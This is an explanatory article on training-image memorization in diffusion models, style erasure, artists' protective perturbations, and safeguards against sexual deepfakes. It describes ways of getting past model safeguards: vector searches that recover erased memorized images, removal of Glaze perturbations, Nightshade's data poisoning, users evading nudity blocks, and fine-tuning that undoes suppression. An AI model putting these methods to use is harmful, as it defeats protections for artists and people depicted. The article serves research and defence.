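A model can memorize particular training images and reproduce them, so it may need those images removed even if it should keep every concept it has learned. For example, Stable Diffusion has memorized the Wikipedia photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, and returns it almost pixel for pixel when given her name. By contrast, it has learned Barack Obama as a concept, so when asked for a photograph of him, it draws a recognisable portrait that doesn't closely match any training image.

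Erasing a concept is the wrong way to stop a model from copying a training image. A developer who wants to block one photograph of a car still wants the model to be able to generate cars. Tests described below also show that a model can usually still reproduce the copied image after erasure.

### How researchers found the copies

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted a generated picture as a copy if it contained an object or background from a training picture, identical apart from small changes such as flipping. They excluded similarities of style because they considered them too subjective. To find candidates, they used SSCD, a network trained to recognise copied images, and treated a similarity score above 0.5 as a likely copy.

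In a study usually cited under the name of Nicholas Carlini, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a much stricter definition. They measured the distance between two pictures a and b, each with d colour values between 0 and 1, as

√(Σ(a_i − b_i)²/d)

If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. A distance of up to 0.15 counted as a copy.

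The group took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 pictures from each. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so the researchers flagged a prompt if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They compared the pictures tile by tile, so that a shared grey background wouldn't be enough. The table includes a later test by Somepalli's group with prompts from real users:

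| Model | Prompts | Pictures generated | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 random training captions | 9,000 | about 170 likely copies of objects or backgrounds |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures | 175 million | 94 training pictures, nearly exact |
| Imagen (Google) | Captions of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures | 500,000 | 23 training pictures, nearly exact |
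| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100,000 prompts from users | 100,000 | about 1,200 likely copies of objects or backgrounds |

Nasr's group inspected the 1,000 most suspicious pictures and found 13 more copies that the distance measure had missed. (The paper gives a total of 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.) Of the extracted pictures, 58% mainly showed a recognisable person, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

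Exact copying was therefore rare in Stable Diffusion, even for the pictures most likely to be copied. The researchers tested Imagen on only its 1,000 most duplicated pictures, so its much higher rate isn't directly comparable. Unusual pictures allow a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

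The counts for partial copies are less certain. Somepalli's group searched less than 1% of the training data in the first test and about 40% in the second, so they must have missed some copies. But simple textures or a similar style also caused some false matches.

### What is known about newer models

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4, and found that models trained on data with duplicates removed still produced "template" copies. These reproduce most of a training image but vary some part of it, such as the design on a phone case.

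Autoregressive generators can memorize too. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports extracting 698 training images from the model VAR-d30. The attack gave the model the first part of a training image's token sequence, so it required more information than a caption.

Evidence on the newest generators is thin because outsiders usually lack the information they need to test for copying. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods rely on aids such as known captions or access to the training set. According to Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts. If no one has found copies in a closed model's output, that is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't copy. The model's owner can run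 a much better test because they have the training data.

### Why models copy

Duplication of images in the training data is the best-known cause of copying. Most of the pictures that Nasr's group extracted from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in its training data. In the set that Somepalli's group searched, a typical picture appeared about 12 times, while the closely copied ones appeared about 34 times.

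Captions also affect how much a model copies. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the same pictures with different kinds of captions. The model copied most when each picture had its own description, less when the captions were random words, and least when every picture had the same caption. A caption specific to one picture seems to help the model reproduce that picture, especially if it also describes the content. When the researchers repeated pictures but varied their captions, more repetition reduced copying.

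Small datasets and long training also increase copying. In the group's first study, a model trained on 300 faces produced mostly near-copies, while one trained on 3,000 copied only occasionally. A model trained on the full face dataset produced faces similar to those in the dataset, but the researchers found no exact copies. Models also memorize visually simple pictures more readily than complex ones.

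### When should training stop?

In principle, a large enough diffusion model should only copy its training images, because the training loss is an average over a finite set of images, and a denoiser that minimised it perfectly would turn any noise into one of them. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin et al., 2025) explains why this usually doesn't happen. A network first learns the broad patterns shared by any sample of similar images. It learns the fine details specific to its own training images much later, and developers normally stop training before then.

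The experiments measured the two stages in small models trained on between 128 and 32,768 grayscale pictures of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. A generated face counted as memorized if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The models produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Memorization began after about 300 steps per training picture.

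With 1,000 pictures, a developer could therefore stop training anywhere between 100,000 and 300,000 steps and get good faces without copies. With 10,000 pictures, the upper limit rises to three million. With 300 pictures, copying would begin at 90,000 steps, before the faces are good, so no stopping point would work. Copying would begin just as the faces become good with about 333 pictures (100,000 ÷ 300).

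Larger models reach both stages sooner. Doubling the network's width halves the number of steps needed to reach each stage, so the range for 1,000 pictures becomes 50,000 to 150,000 steps. Larger datasets still delayed memorization when the researchers used the whole dataset in every step, so that all models had been trained on each picture equally often. How often a model is trained on each picture therefore doesn't fully explain copying.

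These step counts don't carry over to other models. Most developers use Adam, a different training algorithm that reaches both stages in far fewer steps. A more general method is to set some pictures aside and compare the model's loss on them with its loss on the training pictures. In these experiments, the two losses separated some time before copying began, which gives the developer a warning. But both losses are averages, so a developer could easily miss a few hundred heavily duplicated pictures in a collection of millions, and needs to treat those duplicates separately.

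### Removing duplicates and varying captions

A developer can find near-duplicates by converting each picture into a vector with CLIP or SSCD and grouping pictures whose vectors are very similar. Matching only identical files would miss resized or recompressed versions.

Nasr's group tested whether removing duplicates reduces copying on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates, retrained the model and generated about a million pictures. The number of training pictures it reproduced fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The researchers expected a larger effect in models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying depends more on duplication. The 2023 study by Somepalli's group supports this for the most duplicated pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied several of them, while version 2.1, trained after duplicates were removed, copied almost none. However, users' prompts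 still produced likely copies.

For duplicates that remain, the developer can vary the captions. Somepalli's group had a captioning model write 20 descriptions of each picture, then randomly chose one of these or the original caption each time the picture came up in training. They measured how similar generated pictures were to training pictures and used the 95th percentile as the copying score. Varying the captions lowered this score from 0.66 to 0.47 when both pictures and captions were duplicated, and from 0.64 to 0.42 when there were no duplicates. Adding or replacing random words in the user's prompt, which requires no retraining, lowered the score with duplicates only to 0.56.

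Differentially private training caps each picture's influence on the weights and adds noise to the updates, which would put a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one picture. But training failed every time Nasr's group tried it on CIFAR-10.

### Detecting a copy while the model draws it

With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise has a strong influence on the picture. A memorized prompt leads to the same picture from any noise, so the prompt has to pull unusually hard. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure this pull with the two predictions used in guidance:

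d = average over steps of ‖ep − e0‖

A high d suggests a copy. (One sentence in the paper says that memorized prompts fall below the threshold, but its results show the opposite.)

The researchers tested 500 memorized prompts and 2,000 others on the first version of Stable Diffusion. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, checking only the first denoising step of a single picture detected 76% of the memorized prompts and took 0.2 seconds. Checking ten steps detected 94%. Comparing 16 finished pictures with each other, as Nasr's group had done but with SSCD as the similarity measure, detected 52% and took 40 seconds.

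If few prompts are memorized, most alarms would be false, as with other filters, so a service should respond with something milder than a refusal. Wen's group adjust the prompt's vector until d falls, then let the generation continue. They can also show the user which words contribute most to d, including symbols or trivial words that nobody would suspect. Guessing which words to ban works less well. Midjourney blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to prevent copies of a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but other prompts could still recreate it.

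In a later comparison, *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) reported that the adjustment lowered the typical similarity between a generated picture and the memorized original from 0.83 to 0.04. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the adjustment out.

### Can a developer switch off a memorized picture?

Hintersdorf's group tried to stop the copying permanently by disabling neurons in the value matrices of the cross-attention layers. Their method, NeMo, finds neurons that respond far more strongly to a memorized prompt than to ordinary ones and switches them off until the copying stops. It then switches them back on one at a time and keeps off only those needed to prevent the copy.

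Exact copies depended on a median of four neurons, and 28 prompts depended on just one. Switching the neurons off lowered the typical similarity from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. General image quality stayed about the same with up to 750 neurons switched off.

In the paper's results, two neurons accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers. This makes it unlikely that a few neurons contain the pictures. The researchers suggest that such neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network then generate the image.

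Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues tested this by searching for other text vectors that would make the model produce the memorized pictures again. They started from the original caption's vector and adjusted it for 50 steps to fit the memorized picture. The table shows the share of memorized pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced in at least one of ten attempts. Wanda is another method that disables selected weights, and SISS is a fine-tuning method for removing single pictures.

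| | Original caption | Searched vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| ESD | – | 98% |
| Ablating Concepts | – | 97% |
| SISS | – | 39% |
| Full fine-tuning against the search | – | 2% |

A text vector has 59,136 numbers, so the search might have stored the picture in the vector instead of finding it in the model. The controls make this unlikely. The same 50 steps reproduced at most 2% of pictures that the model had not memorized, and forcing the model to draw an arbitrary picture took more than 500 steps.

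The search also succeeded from 100 random starting points for the same picture. The resulting vectors were far apart and produced different activity inside the network, so NeMo and Wanda selected partly different weights for each. This is good evidence that no small set of weights controls every way of reproducing a memorized picture, but it doesn't show where the picture is stored. NeMo's result still holds for the original caption, much as a closed-form edit can block a concept's name without removing the concept.

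The fine-tuning method in the last row changes all the weights. A model treated with NeMo or Wanda first generates substitutes that resemble the memorized pictures without copying them. The developer then repeatedly searches for vectors that make the model copy a memorized picture, and trains it to generate the substitutes in response to those vectors. The training also includes ordinary training pictures to preserve the model's other abilities. After five passes through the data, FID had improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. Training only a LoRA didn't work. But the test used the same kind of search as the training, so a different attack may be better at recovering copies.

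Anyone who runs this search must already have the picture, so the search reveals nothing secret. It matters more for deciding whether the model still contains a copy, which is also a legal question.

### Do the weights contain copies?

The High Court in London considered this question in Getty Images v Stability AI, decided on 4 November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also dropped its copyright claim about the model's output after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports. The remaining claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK.

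The judge in Getty's case against Stability AI accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one. The judgment, as quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes a model that "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over pictures from early versions of the model, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

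That description seems to conflict with the copies that Nasr's group extracted. But Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the court didn't have to resolve the technical question, because both sides agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training pictures. This is reasonable for most pictures, since Nasr's group put Stable Diffusion at 890 million weights and 160 million training pictures, or fewer than six weights per picture. That average doesn't rule out storing a few hundred pictures in much more detail.

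Getty appealed and was due to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Whatever the result, a future claimant whose own picture a model reproduces could dispute the factual point Getty conceded. Blocking the prompt would probably not answer that claim, because it would leave the weights unchanged.

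## Artists' styles: erasure, the dispute over mimicry, and protective changes to images

Artists can object to an image generator even if it never copies their pictures, because users can ask it for new pictures in their style. The best-known case is Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy landscapes for games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Heikkilä reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) that his name was one of the most common prompts in Stable Diffusion within weeks of its release. Users had typed it 93,000 times, roughly ten times as often as Picasso's or Van Gogh's, according to Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It*.

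Fortune reported that Stable Diffusion 2 no longer produced images in Rutkowski's style on request. Stability AI's founder said the company had not filtered out artists' work, so users could presumably still get the style by describing it or by fine-tuning the model on a few of his paintings.

### What artists and developers claim

Artists complain about lost work and lack of consent. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, for *Glaze*, the paper that introduced a protection tool of the same name. Of the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 24% thought it had already affected their own. Most were troubled both by AI art itself and by companies taking their work without permission or payment. The researchers found participants through professional networks, and they asked about expectations rather than measuring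 lost income.

Kelly McKernan, whose style Gandikota's group erased in their first experiments, lives partly on income from commissions and prints sold online. LAION-5B includes more than 50 of McKernan's paintings, used without consent or payment, according to Shan and colleagues' conference talk on *Glaze*. Taking the work offline is a poor solution. Over 95% of the artists in the survey post their work online, and about half of these expected to post less or remove pictures because of AI. Of that half, 55% thought doing so would seriously harm their careers.

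Developers and many users answer that nobody owns a style. They say painters have always borrowed from each other, and someone who asks for a castle in Rutkowski's manner takes no particular picture from him. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt made a similar argument in October 2026, when they asked a judge to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs. They argued that training was fair use and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

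Copyright protects particular expression, not style, so the law favours developers when their models imitate an artist's style. In March 2025, ChatGPT users made huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Legal analysts saw few options for the studio for this reason, according to the website of LightShed, a research project on protection tools. But training a model involves copying whole pictures, which may be unlawful even if the pictures it generates in an artist's style are lawful. In the United States, whether that copying requires permission depends largely on fair use.

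### The lawsuits and what services refuse

The first copyright class action against image-generation companies, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, has been in a California federal court since January 2023 and has no trial date. Artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway for copyright infringement, and Midjourney also under the Lanham Act, the US trademark law. On September 28, 2026, the judge moved the hearing on summary judgment and on whether the case can proceed as a class action to September 29, 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026).

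Film studios have a stronger position than painters because copyright can protect a character. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, calling its generator a "bottomless pit of plagiarism", according to the University of Cambridge. Warner Bros. is now part of the litigation. In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

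Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limits when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Some companies refuse more requests than copyright law clearly requires. After the Ghibli pictures, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. Such a rule protects living artists in ways a court might not, but the company can change the rule at any time.

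### How well does erasing a style work?

Style has no agreed definition, so human judgement is the natural standard. In the user study by Gandikota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's imitations scored about as high as genuine works by a similar artist. A test based on such ratings should therefore include similar artists, since a low rating alone doesn't show how the removal affected other artists in the genre.

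Automated measures are cheaper. One, called CSD, uses a network trained to compare styles regardless of what the pictures show. Another compares Gram matrices, which record how often pairs of visual features occur together:

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p)·F_j(p)

Here F_i(p) is the strength of feature i at position p, as measured by an image-recognition network. Suppose one feature responds to swirls and another to yellow, and a picture has a yellow swirl on the left with strengths 2 and 3. The matrix entry for this pair is 2 × 3 = 6, and it stays 6 if the swirl moves to the right, so the matrix captures texture and colour but not layout.

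*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) used both measures on seven artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 15 pictures per style. In the first three columns, higher numbers mean a larger change from the original model's pictures. CAPE is the paper's own method.

| | Texture (Gram) | Style (CSD) | Drop in CLIP score for the style | Requested objects recognised |
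|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.097 | 0.366 | 4.30 | 93.4% |
| ESD-u | 0.115 | 0.235 | 2.67 | 93.7% |
| MACE | 0.108 | 0.274 | 4.88 | 97.3% |
| SPEED | 0.057 | 0.137 | 2.55 | 95.9% |
| CAPE | 0.149 | 0.248 | 3.01 | 97.5% |

A different method scores best on each of the three style measures, so reporting only one of them can make almost any good method look best. The Gram and CSD columns also count every change, including damage.

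Amara's group found that erasing one artist's style can badly damage similar styles. Erasing a style also spreads damage further than erasing an object does. For each erased concept, Zhang's group examined 24 others, split equally into near, middle and distant groups. When they erased an object, 39% of the damage fell on the near group and 29% on the distant one. When they erased a style, the shares were 35% and 33%, which is almost even. A list of similar artists to preserve is therefore necessary, but it addresses only part of the damage.

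One reason may be that style edits act through more of the network. The researchers copied single cross-attention layers from erased models into the original model. The most important of the 16 layers accounted for 21% of the effect for styles, slightly less than for objects (26%) and much less than for celebrities (72%). This is compatible with the earlier finding that two layers control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the result describes where an edit acts rather than where the model keeps a style.

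CAPE leaves the weights alone and tries to isolate the style during generation. It compares three prompts: the requested content in the protected style, other content in the same style, and the same content in another style. From the resulting image features A, P and N, it finds directions u that maximise

uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

Each Σ is a covariance matrix between two sets of features. The numerator rewards what the two pictures in the same style share, and the λ term penalises what the two pictures with the same content share. CAPE then subtracts γ times the part of each self-attention key and value that lies along the 15 best directions. Setting γ = 1 removes that part entirely. The researchers let γ range from 0.6 to 1.8, so a component of 2 becomes 0.8 at the weakest setting and −1.6 at the strongest, which pushes away from the style.

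### Why the style survives its name

Zhang's group also tried deleting the artist's name from the prompt. Van Gogh's style still appeared when the prompt described his brushwork and colours, or misspelled or translated his name. CAPE weakened the style in all three cases, but it acts only on prompts that ask for the protected style, so a service would first have to recognise those prompts.

Changing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem either, because learned embeddings can bring an erased style back. Someone with a few of the artist's pictures can also fine-tune the model on them. A single artwork can be enough, according to *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning works even for an artist the original model never learned to imitate, and earlier erasure can't remove what the model learns from the new pictures.

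### How Glaze changes a picture

Artists can't edit a company's model, but they can alter their own pictures before posting them. A protective perturbation is a faint change to a picture, meant to interfere with what a model learns from it. Glaze makes a picture's features resemble those of another style while keeping the visible change small.

The program first picks a target style T that is clearly different from the artist's own. A style-transfer model Ω then redraws the artwork x in that style, keeping the same subject and composition. Finally, Glaze searches for a change δ to the original:

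min over δ: ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖², subject to |δ| < p

Φ is the network that turns a picture into features, and |δ| is the visible difference, measured with LPIPS, a score that approximates human perception. The limit p is usually 0.05.

Suppose a picture has just two features, content with a value of 3 and style with a value of 1, and the redrawn version has values of 3 and 5. Because the versions differ only in style, the search uses its limited change on style rather than content. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures learns a style between the two. Earlier protection tools shifted all features at once and changed the style too little.

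*Glaze* reports a test in which artists compared imitations with the originals. The share who judged the artist safe from mimicry rose from 4.6% without protection to 93.3% with it. Raising the limit on alterations to 0.2 increased this only to 96.1%, while the share of artists willing to post the altered pictures fell from 92% to 33%. Protection still succeeded in 87.2% of ratings when only a quarter of the pictures the imitator used had it, which matters to artists who already have unprotected work online.

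Other tools use similar faint changes for different purposes:

| Tool | What it is meant to hinder | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Fine-tuning a model to imitate an artist | Moves the picture's features towards another style |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Fine-tuning a model to make fake pictures of a person | Raises the denoiser's error on the picture |
| PhotoGuard | Editing the picture itself | Suppresses the information in its features |
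| Nightshade | Training a general model on scraped pictures | Makes the model associate a word with the wrong thing |

Nightshade affects everyone who uses a model trained on the altered pictures, not just one imitator. It works because even a huge collection has relatively few pictures for any one word. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that, in a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of the nouns they examined each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures. In their tests, 50 altered pictures were usually enough to make a version of Stable Diffusion draw cows when asked for cars. The damage also spread to related words, so altering pictures labelled "fantasy art" affected "dragon" too. Nightshade is therefore a collective deterrent against scraping, but it does little to hide one artist's style from someone who fine-tunes on that artist's pictures.

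### How much protection survives?

In *Glaze*'s own tests, the protection held up against several attempts to remove it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) came to a very different conclusion in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and a similar tool, Mist, on five historical and five living artists. For each artist, they processed 18 protected pictures with existing, publicly available tools and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. They then asked people to choose between the model's imitations and ones based on unprotected pictures.

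People would prefer imitations made from protected pictures to those made from unprotected ones half the time if protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With the most effective workaround, the median rate was above 40% for all three tools, so less than a fifth of the protection remained on this scale. An imitator who tried four workarounds on protected art and kept the best picture did at least as well as one who made a single attempt with unprotected art.

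Even without any workaround, people preferred the imitations from Glaze-protected pictures 30% of the time, whereas the original tests implied a maximum of 10%. Hönig's group traced the difference mainly to small changes in the fine-tuning software, which an artist can't control. The judges were paid online workers, because most artists the researchers approached declined to take part. Artists might notice more flaws, but art buyers are often not artists either.

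Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a program called *LightShed* on pictures altered with the publicly available tools, so that it learned to recognise the changes and remove them. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any unaltered ones, and it also worked against Glaze. Developers can use it to avoid Nightshade's poison by discarding every flagged picture, which keeps the work out of training as the artists wanted, or they can clean the pictures and train on them.

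Glaze's makers confirmed that the workaround by Hönig's group significantly weakened the first version and had some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 in response. They add that removing the protection also removes detail from the original, so heavily textured art loses the most. Art with smooth, flat colours or in common styles such as anime is more vulnerable. The makers compare Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them.

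The comparison works only for new pictures, which an artist can protect with the latest version, because an update can't protect a copy that someone has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues argue that artists will always be at this disadvantage because they have to act first. They also worry that a false sense of security will lead artists to post work they would otherwise have held back. The makers' best counterargument, given on Glaze's website, is that legal and regulatory processes can take years. The schedule in *Andersen* supports that.

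### Adjusting the protection to the artwork

The same protection can work well on one painting and fail on another, and artists have had no easy way to tell which will happen. Kang and colleagues' method, PATINA, is designed to predict this before the artist posts anything. The researchers protected 300 artworks with six existing methods, not including Glaze, at nine strengths each, and fine-tuned a model on each result. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method were usually hard to protect with the others.

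PATINA therefore makes one short trial run and uses it to predict how all 54 combinations of method and strength would do. It then chooses the weakest one that should be sufficient:

choose the smallest ε such that ŝ(x, m, ε) ≥ γ

Here m is the method, ε its strength, and ŝ the predicted protection of artwork x. A score of 0 means the imitator does as well as with the unprotected picture, and 1 means the protected picture doesn't help the imitator at all. The artist sets the required level γ. At the same average visibility, the share of artworks below the researchers' threshold fell from 17.8% with one fixed setting to 3.8% with PATINA. Among the hardest quarter of artworks, it fell from 48.4% to 3.0%.

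But strong clean-up still defeats much of the protection. Even at the highest strength, the best single method kept only about half of the artworks above the threshold after clean-up. PATINA can warn artists when protection is less likely to survive. By the CSD measure, 33% of the artworks it warned about passed after clean-up, compared with 74% of the others.

The researchers set a modest threshold, the point where raters thought that about half the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, an imitator who makes ten pictures will almost certainly get a usable one. Kang's group ran their tests on Stable Diffusion models and leave open whether the approach carries over to protections designed for newer models such as FLUX.

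### What can an artist gain from each measure?

Erasure helps most when an artist's name is a popular prompt. If a large service erased Rutkowski's name, or refused it, most casual imitation there would probably stop. But the artist has to ask each company separately and depends on it to act. For a little-known artist whom the model can't imitate by name, erasure does almost nothing.

An opt-out addresses consent more directly, because the artist asks developers not to train on the work. It can't change models that already exist, and artists can't enforce it or check whether a developer has complied, as Shan and colleagues point out. A common form is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated programs should avoid. If the file excludes all such programs, it also excludes search engines, which makes the artist harder to find, according to Fast Company Middle East. An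 opt-out is worth making when it has few drawbacks, but it only restricts developers who choose to respect it or are legally required to.

Perturbation is the only one of these measures that artists can apply without anyone's cooperation, and it targets fine-tuning, which the other two can't prevent. It may stop an imitator who uses the pictures as they are, but artists should assume that it will fail against someone willing to remove the perturbation first. It is therefore not a good reason to post a picture that an artist would otherwise keep offline.

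## Real people, sexual images and child abuse imagery

A developer can remove a person's name from an image generator, but anyone with a photograph of that person can supply the face again. Artists have the same problem with their styles. Copying a face can do far more harm, because the new picture may show the person naked or in a sexual act. Such pictures made or shared without the person's consent are usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

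### Removing a named person

To test whether a model has lost a person, researchers usually prompt it with a celebrity's name and have a program identify the face, as in MACE's test with 100 celebrities. Such a program can't recognise private people, so for them a tester could use face verification, in which a network turns each face into a vector and compares a generated face g with a photograph p:

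similarity = g·p / (‖g‖‖p‖)

If g is (1, 0) and p is (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6. The tester counts a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold. They should set that threshold using real photographs of the target and of people who look like the target. Otherwise the test may count the target's sister as a match.

As with any removal, the tester also needs results from the original model. Most private people have fewer pictures online than the few hundred that Verma's group estimated a model needs, so the original model probably can't draw them by name. A score of zero after the edit would then be little evidence that the edit worked. If the developer publishes the edited weights, the edit might even do harm, since an outsider could use TRACER to confirm that someone had asked for the removal.

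### When the face comes from a photograph

Erasing a person's name from an image generator doesn't help when someone uploads that person's photograph for editing, because the face comes from the photograph. A LoRA trained on a few pictures of someone also supplies the face. Tools such as Anti-DreamBooth add noise to pictures to disrupt that training, but they offer little protection once someone removes the noise. To prevent sexual images of real people, a developer therefore has to target nudity rather than identity.

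Websites known as nudifiers sell this kind of editing. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten most popular had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. The reporters tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using one of a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude result for free. At least two sent the picture to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from Alibaba.

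The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming they have consent. This records only the uploader's claim, and the person in the photograph may never hear of it. However, a test with an invented person can't establish whether a site would stop an edit of a real one. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up a legally protected way to test them with photographs donated by volunteers.

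The largest scandal involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that in early 2026 its users made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of people, including children, without their consent. X restricted such edits in January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations that month. Grok drew more public attention to the problem than any of the small nudifier sites had, and by July the EU had adopted a ban on systems that make such pictures.

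Women are the main targets of sexual deepfakes. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. That count includes search results whose pictures may have disappeared or never existed. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. The search also found pages about 22 members that put a link to a nudifier next to their biography or portrait. These pages are perhaps more worrying, because they don't depend on a deepfake already existing.

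### What large services allow

Large services treat ordinary pictures of real people much more leniently than sexual ones. OpenAI allowed its GPT-4o image generator to depict adult public figures but let those people opt out, according to the model's system card. This policy allows satire and political commentary that a ban on all famous faces would rule out. But public figures have to know about the opt-out and make a separate request to each company.

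Companies mostly refuse to generate sexual images of real people. OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a real person naked or in a sexual act, though users can get around the blocks, according to Köver. A service has little choice but to refuse these requests whoever makes them, because it can't tell from the prompt or the photograph whether the person shown has agreed. This denies some consenting adults a lawful use, but that seems fair on a general-purpose service, where a wrong guess would harm someone who isn't in the conversation.

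### FLUX.2, an open model with built-in suppression

A company that releases a model's weights can't rely on refusals. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which describes its FLUX.2 models, gives the most detailed public account of what such a company can do instead. Black Forest Labs is reporting on its own models, although an outside firm, Cinder, tested them.

The company first removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, along with known CSAM, which it identifies with help from the Internet Watch Foundation. It does this partly because a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture, the problem that Creţu's group studied.

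The company then fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. This fine-tuning covers text prompts and uploaded pictures, which most erasure research leaves out. The company also supplies filters, and the licences for its most capable models require users to run them. After release, it monitors misuse and asks websites to take down offending versions.

Cinder tested the models at early, intermediate and final stages of development, using about 3,800 prompts in total. Some prompts were direct requests for forbidden pictures, and others disguised the request. People rather than a classifier judged the results. One criterion for labelling a picture as potential NCII was whether it showed an undressed person who could be identified from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. This is a better test than counting exposed body parts, because the harm comes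 from showing an identifiable person undressed.

Fine-tuning reduced what the company calls vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The five released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The smallest FLUX.2 models, which the company expects people to run at home most often, had the fewest.

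The risk that remains after these percentage reductions depends on the starting rate. If an early version produced forbidden pictures for half of the prompts, the reduction would leave between 1% and 11.5%. If it did so for 5% of them, between 0.1% and 1.15% would remain. The published chart compares each model with the worst one, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so it is better evidence of how the models rank than of their absolute risk. The ranking is also weakened because models that could only generate from text, or only edit pictures, faced just one of the two kinds of attack.

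A more serious gap is that the evaluation did not test the model after fine-tuning or with a LoRA. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this but expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models. The company may be right, since it combined data filtering with suppression, but harmless fine-tuning has weakened each of these protections in other models.

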